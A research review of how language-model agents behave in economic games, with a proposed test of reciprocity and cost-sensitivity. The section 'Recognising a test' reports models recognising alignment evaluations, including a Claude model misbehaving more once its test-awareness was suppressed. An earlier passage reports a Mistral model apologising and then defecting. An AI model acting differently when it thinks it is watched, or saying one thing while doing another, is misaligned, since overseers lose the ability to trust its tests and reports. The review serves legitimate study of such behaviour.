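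What a model expects of others may help to explain its choices. Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, studied 20 models by the following method:

1. They showed a model how much the receivers in five earlier pairs had returned.
2. They asked it what share the next receiver would return.
3. They generated five new pairs from its answer and asked again, for 30 rounds in all.

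Each model saw only five examples at a time, so the starting figures gradually lost their influence and its answers settled on its default predictions. People in trust games return an average of 37 percent of the money they receive, and GPT-4.1's default predictions were closest to that figure. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast predicted lower amounts.

These expectations could serve as the reference share for measuring kindness. A return of 30 percent looks mean to an agent that expects 37 percent, but generous to one that expects 20 percent. An experimenter who uses the same reference for every model could therefore misjudge which acts a model has reason to reward.

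GPT-4.1's expectations were less useful for predicting its own choices. Yan and colleagues showed it one earlier pair, had it play the receiver, and tried to predict its choice by combining that example with its expectations. The predictions correlated with its returns at 0.82. Replacing the model's expectations with human data also gave 0.82, and assuming that every return was equally likely beforehand gave 0.79, so most of the predictive power came from the example. GPT-4.1 seems to have returned roughly what it had just seen another receiver return, which is closer to following a norm than to repaying the sender.

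### Judging without paying

Refusing to help may be unkind when it hurts a reliable partner but justified when it hurts a known cheat. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro make this distinction. The models judged players in a three-player public goods game in which everyone had a good or bad reputation. The prompts used the neutral labels "X" for contributing and "Y" for refusing, and the researchers asked each question 50 times.

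Both models rated contributing as good and refusing as bad, almost regardless of reputation. By that standard, a player who refuses to help two cheats is as bad as a player who cheats. Wei and colleagues found mathematically that cooperation in groups is most stable under a stricter rule. A player in good standing should contribute when all the other players have good reputations, and refuse when exactly one of them has a bad one.

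When the researchers then added background on which norms sustain cooperation, the models became more willing to approve of refusing to help if both of the other players had bad reputations. If only one did, the models still approved less than half the time. Agents that acted on such judgements could treat a justified refusal as an offence and withhold help from players who were holding cheats to account.

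But the models only gave opinions, without giving up any points. If the game doubles each contribution and divides it among the three players, contributing 1 point leaves the giver a third of a point worse off and gives each of the others two-thirds. A model that approves of contributing might not give up that third itself. A model that punished others by refusing to contribute would keep the third, so it would not be making a sacrifice either. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) examined similar questions about pairs of people, and there too the model judged someone else's decision to help or refuse.

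A model's messages can also differ from its next move. In *From Apology to Action* (2026), a Mistral model apologised in all 30 trials in which it had cooperated and its opponent had defected, and wrote that it wanted to rebuild trust. It then frequently defected. A researcher who scored only the messages would have recorded forgiveness, even where the moves looked like retaliation.

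## Do test results predict how agents behave elsewhere?

A company that measures how much an agent will pay to punish wants to know how the agent will treat a real supplier. The score is of little use if the measured trade-off holds only in the game that produced it. The most direct evidence, from October 2026, concerns generosity rather than reciprocity. Three models that looked generous in standard choice questions put themselves first in games, although behaviour in one game helped predict behaviour in another.

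### Choice questions against games

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model first worked through 15 sets of choices. Ten were established tests of people's preferences, and the researchers designed the other five. The model divided tokens between itself and a passive recipient, or chose between tokens for itself and a benefit to the environment.

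Each model then played three games with a scripted partner, for one to five rounds. In every round, both players received 10 tokens and chose a number from 0 to 10:

- **Public goods game.** The number was a contribution. Each token returned less than one token to the contributor but also paid the partner.
- **Collective-risk dilemma.** The number was again a contribution. If the two contributions together fell short of a threshold, both players risked losing some of the tokens they had kept.
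- **Common-pool resource dilemma.** The number was how heavily a player drew on a shared stock that could collapse.

Choices also helped or harmed the environment, and the prompt listed these effects separately from the tokens. The prompt also included the partner's rule, such as always giving 5 or copying the model's previous move.

To put both kinds of test on one scale, Abels and colleagues fitted the same formula to each:

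U = m × [(1 − a) × own payoff + a × partner's payoff] − g × payoff gap + e × environmental outcome

The weight m is the importance of money, and a is the partner's share of that weight. The researchers estimated these preferences together with several kinds of imperfect decision-making. In the games, an agent could choose imprecisely, discount later rounds, look only one round ahead, favour its last move or pick at random. Otherwise, an agent that planned badly and failed to foresee the collapse of a shared stock would be mistaken for a greedy one.

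When the models had no persona, a was about 0.5 in the choice questions and close to zero in every game. If the payoff gap and the environment don't matter, an agent will help its partner whenever the price is below a ÷ (1 − a). That limit is 1 when a is 0.5 and about 0.05 when a is 0.05. Suppose a contributed token returns 0.6 to the contributor and 0.9 to the partner. The contributor loses 0.4 to give the partner 0.9, so the price is 0.44. In a single round, an agent with an a of 0.5 should contribute all its tokens, and an agent with an a of 0.05 should contribute none.

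The weight on the environment was also much lower in the games, while the weight on the payoff gap was near zero in both kinds of test. Difficulty with planning can't fully explain the change. Abels and colleagues analyzed the final rounds separately, where there was nothing left to plan, and all three models still earned more for themselves than their answers to the choice questions predicted.

Reasoning effort might explain some of the difference. The paper's supplement specifies low reasoning effort for the choice questions but gives no setting for the games. Li and Shirado found that reasoning made models less cooperative, so more reasoning in the games could have made these models more selfish. The other person's role also changed, from a passive recipient to a player with their own tokens.

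### Predicting one game from another

Abels and colleagues then used the numbers they had fitted in one game, unchanged, to predict choices in another. They compared these predictions with those of a perfect planner that followed the agent's instructions exactly. In most comparisons, the predictions from the transferred numbers matched the agent's actual choice at least as often as the planner's did. The exceptions were predictions of the common-pool game for Qwen, and predictions of the public goods game from the common-pool game for Muse. Numbers fitted in the collective-risk dilemma best predicted choices in the other two games, perhaps because that game shares features with both.

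This result is less encouraging because all these agents had personas. An agent that reads "your priority is to improve your own material outcome" before both games has a reason to behave consistently that an agent without a persona lacks. For agents without personas, the evidence of consistency is that *a* stayed near zero in all three games.

The formula also has no term for reciprocity. It gives the partner the same weight whether the partner contributed everything or nothing, and that weight can't be negative. Suppose an agent would give up 0.3 points to add a point to a generous partner's payoff, and the same amount to take a point from a stingy one. Fitting a single weight would average the two responses and might give an estimate near zero, which wouldn't show that the agent is indifferent to how its partner behaves.

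The tests gave such an agent little opportunity to reciprocate. The partner followed a disclosed rule, much like the player in Rabin's example who is forced to cooperate and so shows no kindness by doing it. None of the games let a player pay specifically to punish. The researchers used only the dictator choices from Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk's instruments, and in those choices the other person has not yet done anything to reward or punish. The study therefore gives reason to doubt that a reciprocity score from choice questions will predict behavior in games, but it didn't measure whether such a score does.

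### Instructions, roles and stories

Operators usually give an agent instructions, and these can change its behaviour more than the choice of game does. Abels and colleagues wrote 24 personas that differed in how much they cared about their own payoff, other people's payoffs, equality and the environment. Among personas that cared about money, the average a in the games was 0.05 for those told to value only their own payoff and 0.93 for those told to value only other people's.

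Finer differences in the personas' priorities did not show up in the games. Personas meant to put a third of their weight on money averaged 0.47, and those meant to put half on it averaged 0.48. Even a simple instruction could work in one game and not in another. A persona told to care only about the environment gave it a weight of 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma but 0.42 in the common-pool game. Each persona had only one wording, so a different description of the same priorities might have worked better or worse.

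An older experiment tested whether instructions change how agents respond to their partners. Phelps and Russell (2025), in *The machine psychology of cooperation*, assigned roles such as "ruthless equities trader" and "selfless philanthropist" to three versions of GPT-3.5. The agents then played six rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with scripted partners. One partner always cooperated, one always defected, and two played tit-for-tat, one of them opening with a defection.

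The last column of the table gives the odds of cooperating with a partner that always cooperated, divided by the odds of cooperating with one that always defected. The column covers only the March 2023 version of the model.

| Role | Average cooperation, all versions and partners | Odds of cooperating with a cooperator, relative to a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 67% | 2.2 |
| Cooperative | 62% | 4.1 |
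| No particular attitude | 56% | 3.5 |
| Selfish | 41% | 2.5 |
| Competitive | 34% | 0.9 |

The altruistic agents cooperated most, but they distinguished less between the two partners than the cooperative agents did. The competitive agents made no clear distinction. A company that tells its agent to be generous may therefore make it less likely to respond when a partner takes advantage of it.

The results also depended on the version of the model. By November 2023, altruistic agents cooperated at least three quarters of the time with every type of partner. GPT-3.5 is now obsolete, so the exact figures are weak evidence of how current models behave.

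The story around a game can have an equally large effect. Phelps and Russell describe an experiment by Lorè and Heydari in which GPT-4 played the prisoner's dilemma with four different background stories. GPT-4 cooperated as much as possible when the prompt described a chat between two friends, and as little as possible when it described company heads, industry leaders or colleagues competing for a promotion. An experimenter who used only the story about friends would have badly misjudged how GPT-4 would behave in a business negotiation.

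### Recognising a test

An agent may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites a finding that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could recognise tests of whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and often understood their exact purpose. According to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), Anthropic adjusted the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make it less likely to mention being tested. In some cases, the model then became more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it.

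In that paper's own tests, frontier models very rarely wrote that they might be in a test. They may have recognised tests more often than this, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Searching an agent's reasoning for the word "experiment" will therefore miss some cases.

These studies didn't use economic games, and no published work appears to have measured how often models recognise a standard game or change their play when they do. It is also unclear which way their play would change. An agent that suspects researchers are watching for fairness might return more in a trust game, while one that recognises a textbook problem might give the selfish answer.

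Some experiments tell the agent that it is in a study. Phelps and Russell showed every agent a shortened information sheet for a psychology study, and one of the three prompts in their comparison group began by calling the agent a participant in a psychology experiment. Of the other two, one called the agent a helpful assistant and one was blank. The published averages combine all three prompts, so they don't show whether calling the agent a participant changed its behavior.

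Agents recognizing that they are being tested could also contribute to the gap that Abels and colleagues found. A long series of questions about sharing tokens looks like a test of generosity, perhaps more so than a game with a shrinking stock. The study's design can't separate this explanation from the others.

### From one agent to a group

Even an accurate profile of one agent may not predict what a group of such agents will do. Suppose every agent in a public goods game contributes 2 tokens plus 0.8 tokens for each token the others contributed on average in the previous round. If they all start by contributing 10 tokens, they will keep contributing 10. If the response is 0.9, contributions rise to 11, then 11.9, and eventually approach 20. A test of individual agents could easily miss this difference of 0.1, which doubles the group's eventual contributions.

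Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, studied groups of 12 copies of one model. Each agent started with 10 units of a resource. In every round the agents formed random pairs, and one member of each pair could give units to the other, who received twice as many. Each agent then switched roles for the next round and got a new partner. No two agents met twice, so an agent could not repay a donor directly. But it could see how generous its current partner had been to another agent, and how generous that agent had been before that, up to three steps back.

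After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and then the game began again. It ran for ten generations in all. Agents were prompted to finish with as many units as possible. If nobody gave anything, each agent would end with 10 units. If everybody always gave everything, the average would be 30,720, because the total would double in almost every round.

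Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative over the generations, while groups of GPT-4o became less cooperative and Gemini 1.5 Flash showed no clear trend. In a shorter paper with the same title, Vallinder and Hughes (2025) plotted average final resources on axes that ran to 6,000 for Claude, 600 for Gemini and 40 for GPT-4o. Developers have since replaced all three models.

The five runs of Claude produced societies that differed substantially from one another, as did the five runs of Gemini. The researchers suggest that small differences at the start, such as the strategies the first agents happen to write, can have large effects later. A score for one agent would be the same in all five runs, so it couldn't predict which group would prosper.

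An agent that gives to everyone would score highest on a test of generosity, but it can weaken its group. In a group where most agents give only to partners with a good record, agents that give to everyone earn just as much as the others while there are no free-riders, so they can become common. Free-riders can then prosper because too few agents refuse them.

Larger simulations raise a further difficulty because altruism in them can require little sacrifice. In *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (Li, Jia and Zhao, 2025), 225 agents chose where to live among nine blocks. Residents were happiest when their block was half full, and minded overcrowding less than emptiness. An agent in a block with 20 residents could raise its own score from 0.8 to 0.9 by becoming the thirtieth resident of another block, but the other residents of the two blocks would lose a total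 of 1.34 points. By staying put, the agent would give up only about 0.07 points for each point it spared the others.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 consistently put the group first. The reasoning models o1-mini and o3-mini put themselves first. However, they became significantly more altruistic when agents could read and post on a shared message board, an effect that would not appear in a test of an isolated agent.

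DeepSeek-R1's behaviour here looks very different from that in Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma, where it never cooperated in 100 trials. Cooperating there meant giving up 0.5 points for each point the partner gained, which may explain the difference. But Li and colleagues also instructed their agents to consider the welfare of the whole system, so their results may partly measure obedience to that instruction.

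### Paying to punish in a group

In a group, everyone can benefit when one member pays to punish. In Fehr and Gächter's game, each token in the common project pays 0.4 tokens to each of four players. If one player spends 2 tokens punishing a free-rider, who then contributes 10 more, the punisher receives 4 tokens from the project, for a net gain of 2. The other two players gain 4 each without paying anything. An agent that readily punishes when no one else can may therefore leave punishment to others in a group.

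In one variant of their game, Vallinder and Hughes let agents spend units to remove twice as many from another agent. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher with this option than without it, but groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o did not. The effect of a rule can therefore depend on the model.

The benefit to Claude's groups doesn't show that its agents were willing to make a sacrifice. Only the richest half survived each generation, so an agent that spent 1 unit to remove 2 from a rival could improve its own chances. The threat of punishment can also keep agents generous even if nobody carries it out. Removing a unit always cost half a unit, so the variant can't measure how agents respond to a change in cost.

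The model also matters in public goods games. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) reports that in the experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, models without reasoning contributed 69 to 94 percent of their tokens, while reasoning models contributed 27 to 63 percent. Li and Shirado's tests of individual agents found a difference in the same direction.

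Tests of individual agents are a less reliable guide to punishment. In Li and Shirado's trials, GPT-4o paid to punish a player that took points from another player 98 times out of 100. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' groups, it punished very rarely compared with how often it rewarded. It may have punished less because punishing cost more in the groups (0.33 instead of 0.2). It may also have had few offenders to punish, or left the punishing to other members.

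Whether punishment works in a group also depends on who learns about it. An agent that can't see that free-riders lose tokens has no reason to contribute more. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) studies groups of LLM agents that have managers and hold elections, and includes a setting that controls how visible punishments are. An experimenter can use such a setting to change what the rest of the group sees while keeping the agents and the cost of punishing the same.

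## How to build a test of reciprocity and cost-sensitivity

No published standard exists for testing whether an AI agent reciprocates and how cost changes its response. The test below combines designs that researchers have used separately, and nobody appears to have run the whole combination. The point values are invented, so an experimenter can change them as long as the relations between them stay the same.

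### Check what the points are worth

The experimenter should tell the agent whether it keeps the points itself or earns them for a user whose account it manages. The prompt shouldn't instruct the agent to earn as many points as possible, because obedience could then be mistaken for selfishness. Next, the experimenter checks that the agent prefers more points when its choice affects nobody else. The agent should choose between 5 points and 8, and should also decide whether to give up points at every fee level used later in the test, with nothing offered in return. If an agent gives up 3 points for nothing, it may not value points, and the experimenter can't use its later choices to tell how it weighs the cost of punishing.

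It also helps to offer the agent 3 points for removing 12 from a partner that has just kept everything for itself. Self-interest, retaliation and a dislike of inequality all favour accepting. An agent that refuses may have learned to avoid harming anyone. Without this check, it would look like an agent that is unwilling to give up points to punish.

Some models fail checks of this kind. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, changed the ultimatum game so that a responder who rejected an offer received 40 of the 100 points instead of nothing. Rejecting an offer of 37 therefore earned the responder 3 more points than accepting it, and would also satisfy a wish to punish low offers. Each model faced a fixed series of offers from 10 to 50. Only one of the twelve models, the only one trained to reason, began accepting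 offers at the point where the payoffs required it. Two moved their acceptance threshold part of the way, two moved it in the wrong direction, and three never had a threshold. All twelve models could run on a single consumer graphics card, so larger models may do better.

The agent also has to understand the rules. Wang and colleagues recommend comprehension questions, especially for complex tasks. For this test, the questions should cover what each player will have if the agent pays, who or what decided the split, and whether the two will meet again. Asking them in a copy of the conversation keeps the answers from influencing the decision. The experimenter should set the pass mark in advance and replace any wording that fails before looking at the choices the agent made under that wording.

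### The core game

The agent and its partner each start with 24 points, and the partner divides another 40 between them in steps of 5. Kindness and unkindness are measured relative to an even split. Unkindness rises from 0 to 1 as the agent's share falls from 20 to 0, and kindness rises from 0 to 1 as the share grows from 20 to 40.

The agent can then pay a fee to remove 12 points from the partner or, in other trials, to add 12 points. The fee is 0, 3, 6, 12 or 24, so each point removed or added costs 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1 or 2. Nine splits, five fees and two actions give 90 combinations. The agent can also reward unkind partners and punish kind ones, so that the test can detect unconditional altruism and spite.

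A meaner split makes punishment cheaper in the ultimatum game, but not here, because the agent always removes 12 points. The highest price also helps rule out inequity aversion. If the partner kept all 40 points, paying 24 to punish takes the agent from 24 points to 0 and the partner from 64 to 52, so the gap grows from 40 to 52. An agent that still pays isn't trying to reduce inequality. No price can rule out inequity aversion for rewards, because rewarding the partner after the kindest split always narrows the gap. Only a comparison with a random split can separate reciprocity from inequity aversion in that case.

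A program should draw the fee at random, and the prompt should say so. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) warns that models infer unstated circumstances from small changes in a prompt. Told that a product costs $8 instead of $5, a model may assume that the whole market has changed. A high fee could similarly suggest that the experimenter disapproves of punishing, and the agent might respond to that disapproval instead of the fee.

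Each decision should happen in a fresh conversation, so that the agent can't see the fee changing and guess what the experimenter is studying. Putting many decisions into one prompt can also make choices erratic. When Wang and colleagues asked a small Llama model to make 25 sharing decisions in one prompt, its consistency score fell from 0.968 to 0.756. They recommend asking questions one at a time in a continuing conversation, as in experiments on people, but that would let the agent compare fees.

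A yes-or-no choice is easy to analyse but can't show whether the agent punishes in proportion to the offence, so in a second version the agent names any amount up to 12 points. In half of these trials it states how many points it will remove, and in the other half how many it will spend, to expose an agent that gives the same number whatever the price. Wang and colleagues found that replacing open answers with a list of options significantly changed 55 percent of the results they compared across five decisions and four models. If the two versions show different effects of price, the answer format may be responsible.

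### A worked response

Suppose an agent's choices fit this formula, in which u is the partner's unkindness and p is the price:

log-odds of punishing = −1 + 4u − 3p

The odds are the chance of punishing divided by the chance of not punishing, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. If the partner kept everything and the price is 0.25, the log-odds are −1 + 4 − 0.75 = 2.25. The chance of punishing is then 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2.25)), or about 0.90. Here are the chances for three splits:

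| Price | Even split (u = 0) | Agent gets 10 of 40 (u = 0.5) | Agent gets nothing (u = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.05 |

This agent sometimes harms a partner that split the points evenly, so only the increase above that baseline can be a response to unkindness. The effect of price also looks uneven, although the formula always subtracts 3p. After the worst split, raising the price from 0 to 0.25 lowers the chance of harm by only 5 percentage points, while raising it from 0.5 to 1 lowers it by 32. An experimenter who tested only the two lowest prices could easily conclude that this agent ignores cost.

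One unit of unkindness offsets a price rise of about 1.33 (4 divided by 3), so half a unit offsets about 0.67. For example, the agent punishes 56 percent of the time both when u is 0.5 and the price is 0.25 and when u is 1 and the price is 0.92.

This ratio is often easier to compare between agents than either number alone. An agent that follows −0.5 + 2u − 1.5p responds half as strongly to both unkindness and price, but its ratio is the same, so it makes the same trade-off with more randomness.

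The human results from Liu and colleagues allow a rough calculation of the same kind. In their regression, the log-odds of punishing fell by 0.81 for each standard deviation of the fee, which was 2.9 points, and rose by 1.01 for each standard deviation of unfairness, which was about 1.7 points if the six splits came up equally often. One more point kept by the divider therefore offset a fee about 2 points higher, partly because the price of punishing was lower for meaner splits in their game.

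### Change one thing at a time

To vary only the stakes, the experimenter multiplies every quantity, including the fees and the 12 points, by the same number. Factors of 2, 10 and 100 keep all the numbers whole, which matters because Han and colleagues saw the largest changes in behaviour when payoffs were small fractions. If the agent punishes less at high stakes, the ratio of the effect of unkindness to the effect of price helps explain why. Wang and colleagues found that a small Qwen model became less consistent as stakes rose, and lower consistency alone would shrink both effects together without changing their ratio. A change in the ratio would mean the agent was making a different trade-off.

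The random version keeps the splits and fees but replaces the partner's choice with a random draw. Suppose the agent's response to the split then falls from 4u to 1.5u. After the worst split at a price of 0.25, it would punish 44 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent when the partner chose. The remaining 1.5 is a response to the unequal outcome, and the 2.5 drop is the response to the partner's choice. That 2.5 offsets a price rise of 2.5 ÷ 3, or 0.83.

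The core game should be one-shot, with a prompt stating that the players won't meet again and that no future partner will learn what the agent did. Two repeated versions can test how the prospect of more rounds changes the agent's behavior. In the first, each round has an 80 percent chance of being followed by another, and in the second, the players know which round is last. The experimenter should compare that last round with an earlier one at the same split and fee, because partners may behave differently by the end.

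The experimenter then changes the wording. Bin Tareaf separates changes that present the same information differently, such as a table instead of a sentence, from changes in what agents are told, such as a moral framing. The first kind altered behaviour in 8 of 71 comparisons and the second in 56 of 111. But even swapping the order of two actions lowered one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points, so a program should shuffle the order of "pay" and "don't pay" in every trial.

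Renaming the action from "punish" to "deduct" belongs to the second kind, because "punish" implies that the partner did something wrong. If the agent pays only when the prompt says "punish", it may be reacting to that hint. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* includes a ready-made prompt for each of its four names for the sanction. At least one version should move the game to an unfamiliar setting, such as two agents dividing storage space, with amounts that don't appear in well-known experiments. Bin Tareaf also asks each model, outside the game, whether it can name the experiment from its instructions. An agent that recognises the game may still respond to its payoffs, but recognition makes the new setting more important.

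### What five kinds of agent would do

The table gives the expected behaviour of five simplified agents. The selfish agent considers only its points in the current round. The strategic reciprocator is also selfish but considers later rounds too. The inequity-averse agent dislikes being behind and will pay 0.25 per point to narrow the gap. The all-or-none punisher retaliates in full for any unkind choice, whatever the price. The intrinsic reciprocator responds to the partner's choice, how kind or unkind it was, and the price. Every row describes a one-shot game unless marked otherwise.

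| Condition | Selfish | Inequity-averse | All-or-none punisher | Strategic reciprocator | Intrinsic reciprocator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punishing is free | No pattern | Punishes partners that are ahead | Punishes every unkind partner | No pattern | Punishes unkind partners, the worst most often |
| Partner kept all 40, price 0.25 | Doesn't pay | Pays | Pays | Doesn't pay | Usually pays |
| Partner kept all 40, price 2 | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay | Pays | Doesn't pay | Rarely pays |
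| Partner kept 25 of 40, price 0.25 | Doesn't pay | Pays | Pays | Doesn't pay | Sometimes pays |
| Random draw gave the partner all 40, price 0.25 | Doesn't pay | Pays | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay |
| Partner kept all 40, price 0.25, more rounds likely | Doesn't pay | Pays | Pays | Pays if it expects to gain later | Usually pays |
| Same, but in a known last round | Doesn't pay | Pays | Pays | Doesn't pay | Usually pays |
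| Partner gave all 40, price of reward 0.25 | Doesn't pay | Pays if it minds being ahead enough | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay | Usually pays |
| Every amount ten times larger | No change | No change | No change | No change | Could change in either direction |

No single row is enough to identify the intrinsic reciprocator. After the worst split at a price of 0.25, three of the five agents pay. At that price, only the random draw distinguishes the inequity-averse agent from the intrinsic reciprocator. A high price is needed to clearly distinguish the all-or-none punisher from both.

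Real agents will probably mix these motives. The agent that punishes 44 percent of the time after a random draw and 90 percent after a choice partly matches the second column and partly matches the last. An agent could also match different columns for punishment and reward, so the experimenter should fit a separate formula to each.

### From scripted partners to live ones

Scripted partners come first because they ensure that the agent faces every split. If a model plays against copies of itself that always offer an even split, the experimenter learns nothing about how it responds to unkindness. This is why Bin Tareaf had to add the fixed series of offers.

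The statement "your partner chose this split" is false if the experimenter's script chose it. To make it true, the experimenter can first ask many LLM agents to divide the 40 points, then replay their choices. Rare splits, such as giving everything away, may take many attempts to collect, because an agent told to make one would be following orders instead of choosing.

In the next stage, agents play each other, and the experimenter uses the formula from the scripted games to predict what they will do. If the formula predicts that an agent will punish 56 percent of the time after a certain split, but the agent punishes 20 percent of the time, the scripted result doesn't carry over even to this slightly different game. Abels and colleagues test their predictions on scenarios they left out when fitting the formula. They leave out every repetition of a scenario, because predicting the tenth answer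 to a question is too easy if the other nine helped to fit the formula.

Copies of a model also share its quirks. In another of Bin Tareaf's games, 24 agents had to settle on one name from a list of ten. They all saw the names in the same order and seemed to agree without negotiating. When each saw its own random order, agreement took one and a half to two and a half times as long in seven of eight models. Two copies that both choose the first option can likewise seem to be returning each other's kindness, so each should get its own order of options.

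### Sample prompts as well as answers

Counting repeated answers from one model as separate subjects makes the results look more certain than they are, as *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) points out. Suppose an agent punishes 50 percent of the time on average, but the rate varies between equally reasonable wordings with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. A thousand answers to a single wording estimate that wording's rate with a standard error of 1.6 points. But that rate could easily be 15 points away from the average across wordings, and more answers to the same prompt won't help. Spreading the 1,000 answers over 20 wordings reduces the standard error for the average to about 3.7 points, and spreading them over 100 reduces it to about 2.1.

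With 20 wordings, the 90 combinations in the core game need 1,800 conversations for one answer each. Some should be repeated to show how much the agent's choices vary when nothing has changed. Abels and colleagues ran 100 of their 500 scenarios for each game ten times and the rest once. Running a fifth of the core game's conversations ten times each would add 3,240 conversations. To calculate uncertainty, Abels and colleagues resampled whole scenarios instead of individual rounds. The experimenter here would resample wordings, keeping all the answers to each wording together. When agents play each other over several rounds, each pair or group counts as one observation, because its members influence one another.

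The number of models tested also limits the conclusion. Lin advises treating comparisons of fewer than about five models as descriptions of those models only. A thorough test of three models can therefore show that those three reciprocate, but not that AI agents in general do.

Lin also recommends choosing the main comparisons before collecting data, because researchers can easily test many prompts and find a striking result by chance. This test has three comparisons each for punishment and reward: the effect of the split, the effect of price, and the difference between chosen and random splits. The experimenter corrects for making six tests and labels everything else exploratory. The experimenter should stop collecting data once the estimates reach a chosen precision, such as a margin of 5 percentage points, and not as soon as a result becomes statistically significant.

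Counting unreadable replies as zero punishment can make price appear to have an effect when it has none. The parser in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* counted them this way. Suppose an agent punishes in half of its readable replies at every price, but one reply in five is unreadable when the price is high. The recorded punishment rate would fall from 50 to 40 percent even though price had no effect. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting the share of invalid answers, which only 4 of the 12 published studies they reviewed did. This test should report that share separately for each price and split.

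Wang and colleagues suggest using the developer's default temperature. Setting it to zero doesn't guarantee identical answers, according to Lin, and it doesn't show how the agent responds to other wordings. Developers also update models without notice, so the experimenter should record the exact version and date. Chen and colleagues propose that any certificate based on such games should cover a particular model version, system prompt, set of tools and area of use, and require a new test when any of them changes.

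### What the results would justify

An agent that fails the payoff or comprehension checks should not be classified, even if its choices resemble human ones. An agent that passes counts as reciprocating only if it pays a positive fee in the one-shot game, and does so more often when the partner chose the split than when a random draw produced the same split. The difference has to hold across wordings and in the unfamiliar setting. If it appears only for punishment, the claim should be limited to negative reciprocity. If the agent pays only when more rounds are likely, the evidence supports instrumental reciprocity.

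An agent counts as cost-sensitive only if it punishes or rewards less as the price rises, with the split and the stake unchanged. This drop should appear whether the agent states how much it will spend or how much it will remove. An agent that punishes unkind partners when it is free to do so, but never at a price of 0.25, may be extremely cost-sensitive. Adding a fee of 1 point, which is a price of 0.08, would show where it stops punishing.

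An agent can reciprocate without being cost-sensitive, like the all-or-none punisher, or be cost-sensitive without reciprocating, like the inequity-averse agent. Lin advises naming the measured behaviour before using a term from human psychology. For example, "punishes more after a chosen split than after a random one" describes only what the test measured, unlike "resents unfairness".

A conclusion of "neither" also needs evidence, because a small or noisy test can miss a real effect. Bin Tareaf compared models with people using equivalence tests, which check whether a difference is small enough to ignore. The same method works here. Suppose the experimenter decides in advance that differences of less than 5 percentage points don't matter. If the gap between chosen and random splits is 1 point, with a confidence interval from −2 to 4, the agent doesn't reciprocate to any degree that matters.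 If the interval runs from −3 to 20, the agent may or may not reciprocate, and the experimenter needs to test more wordings before deciding.
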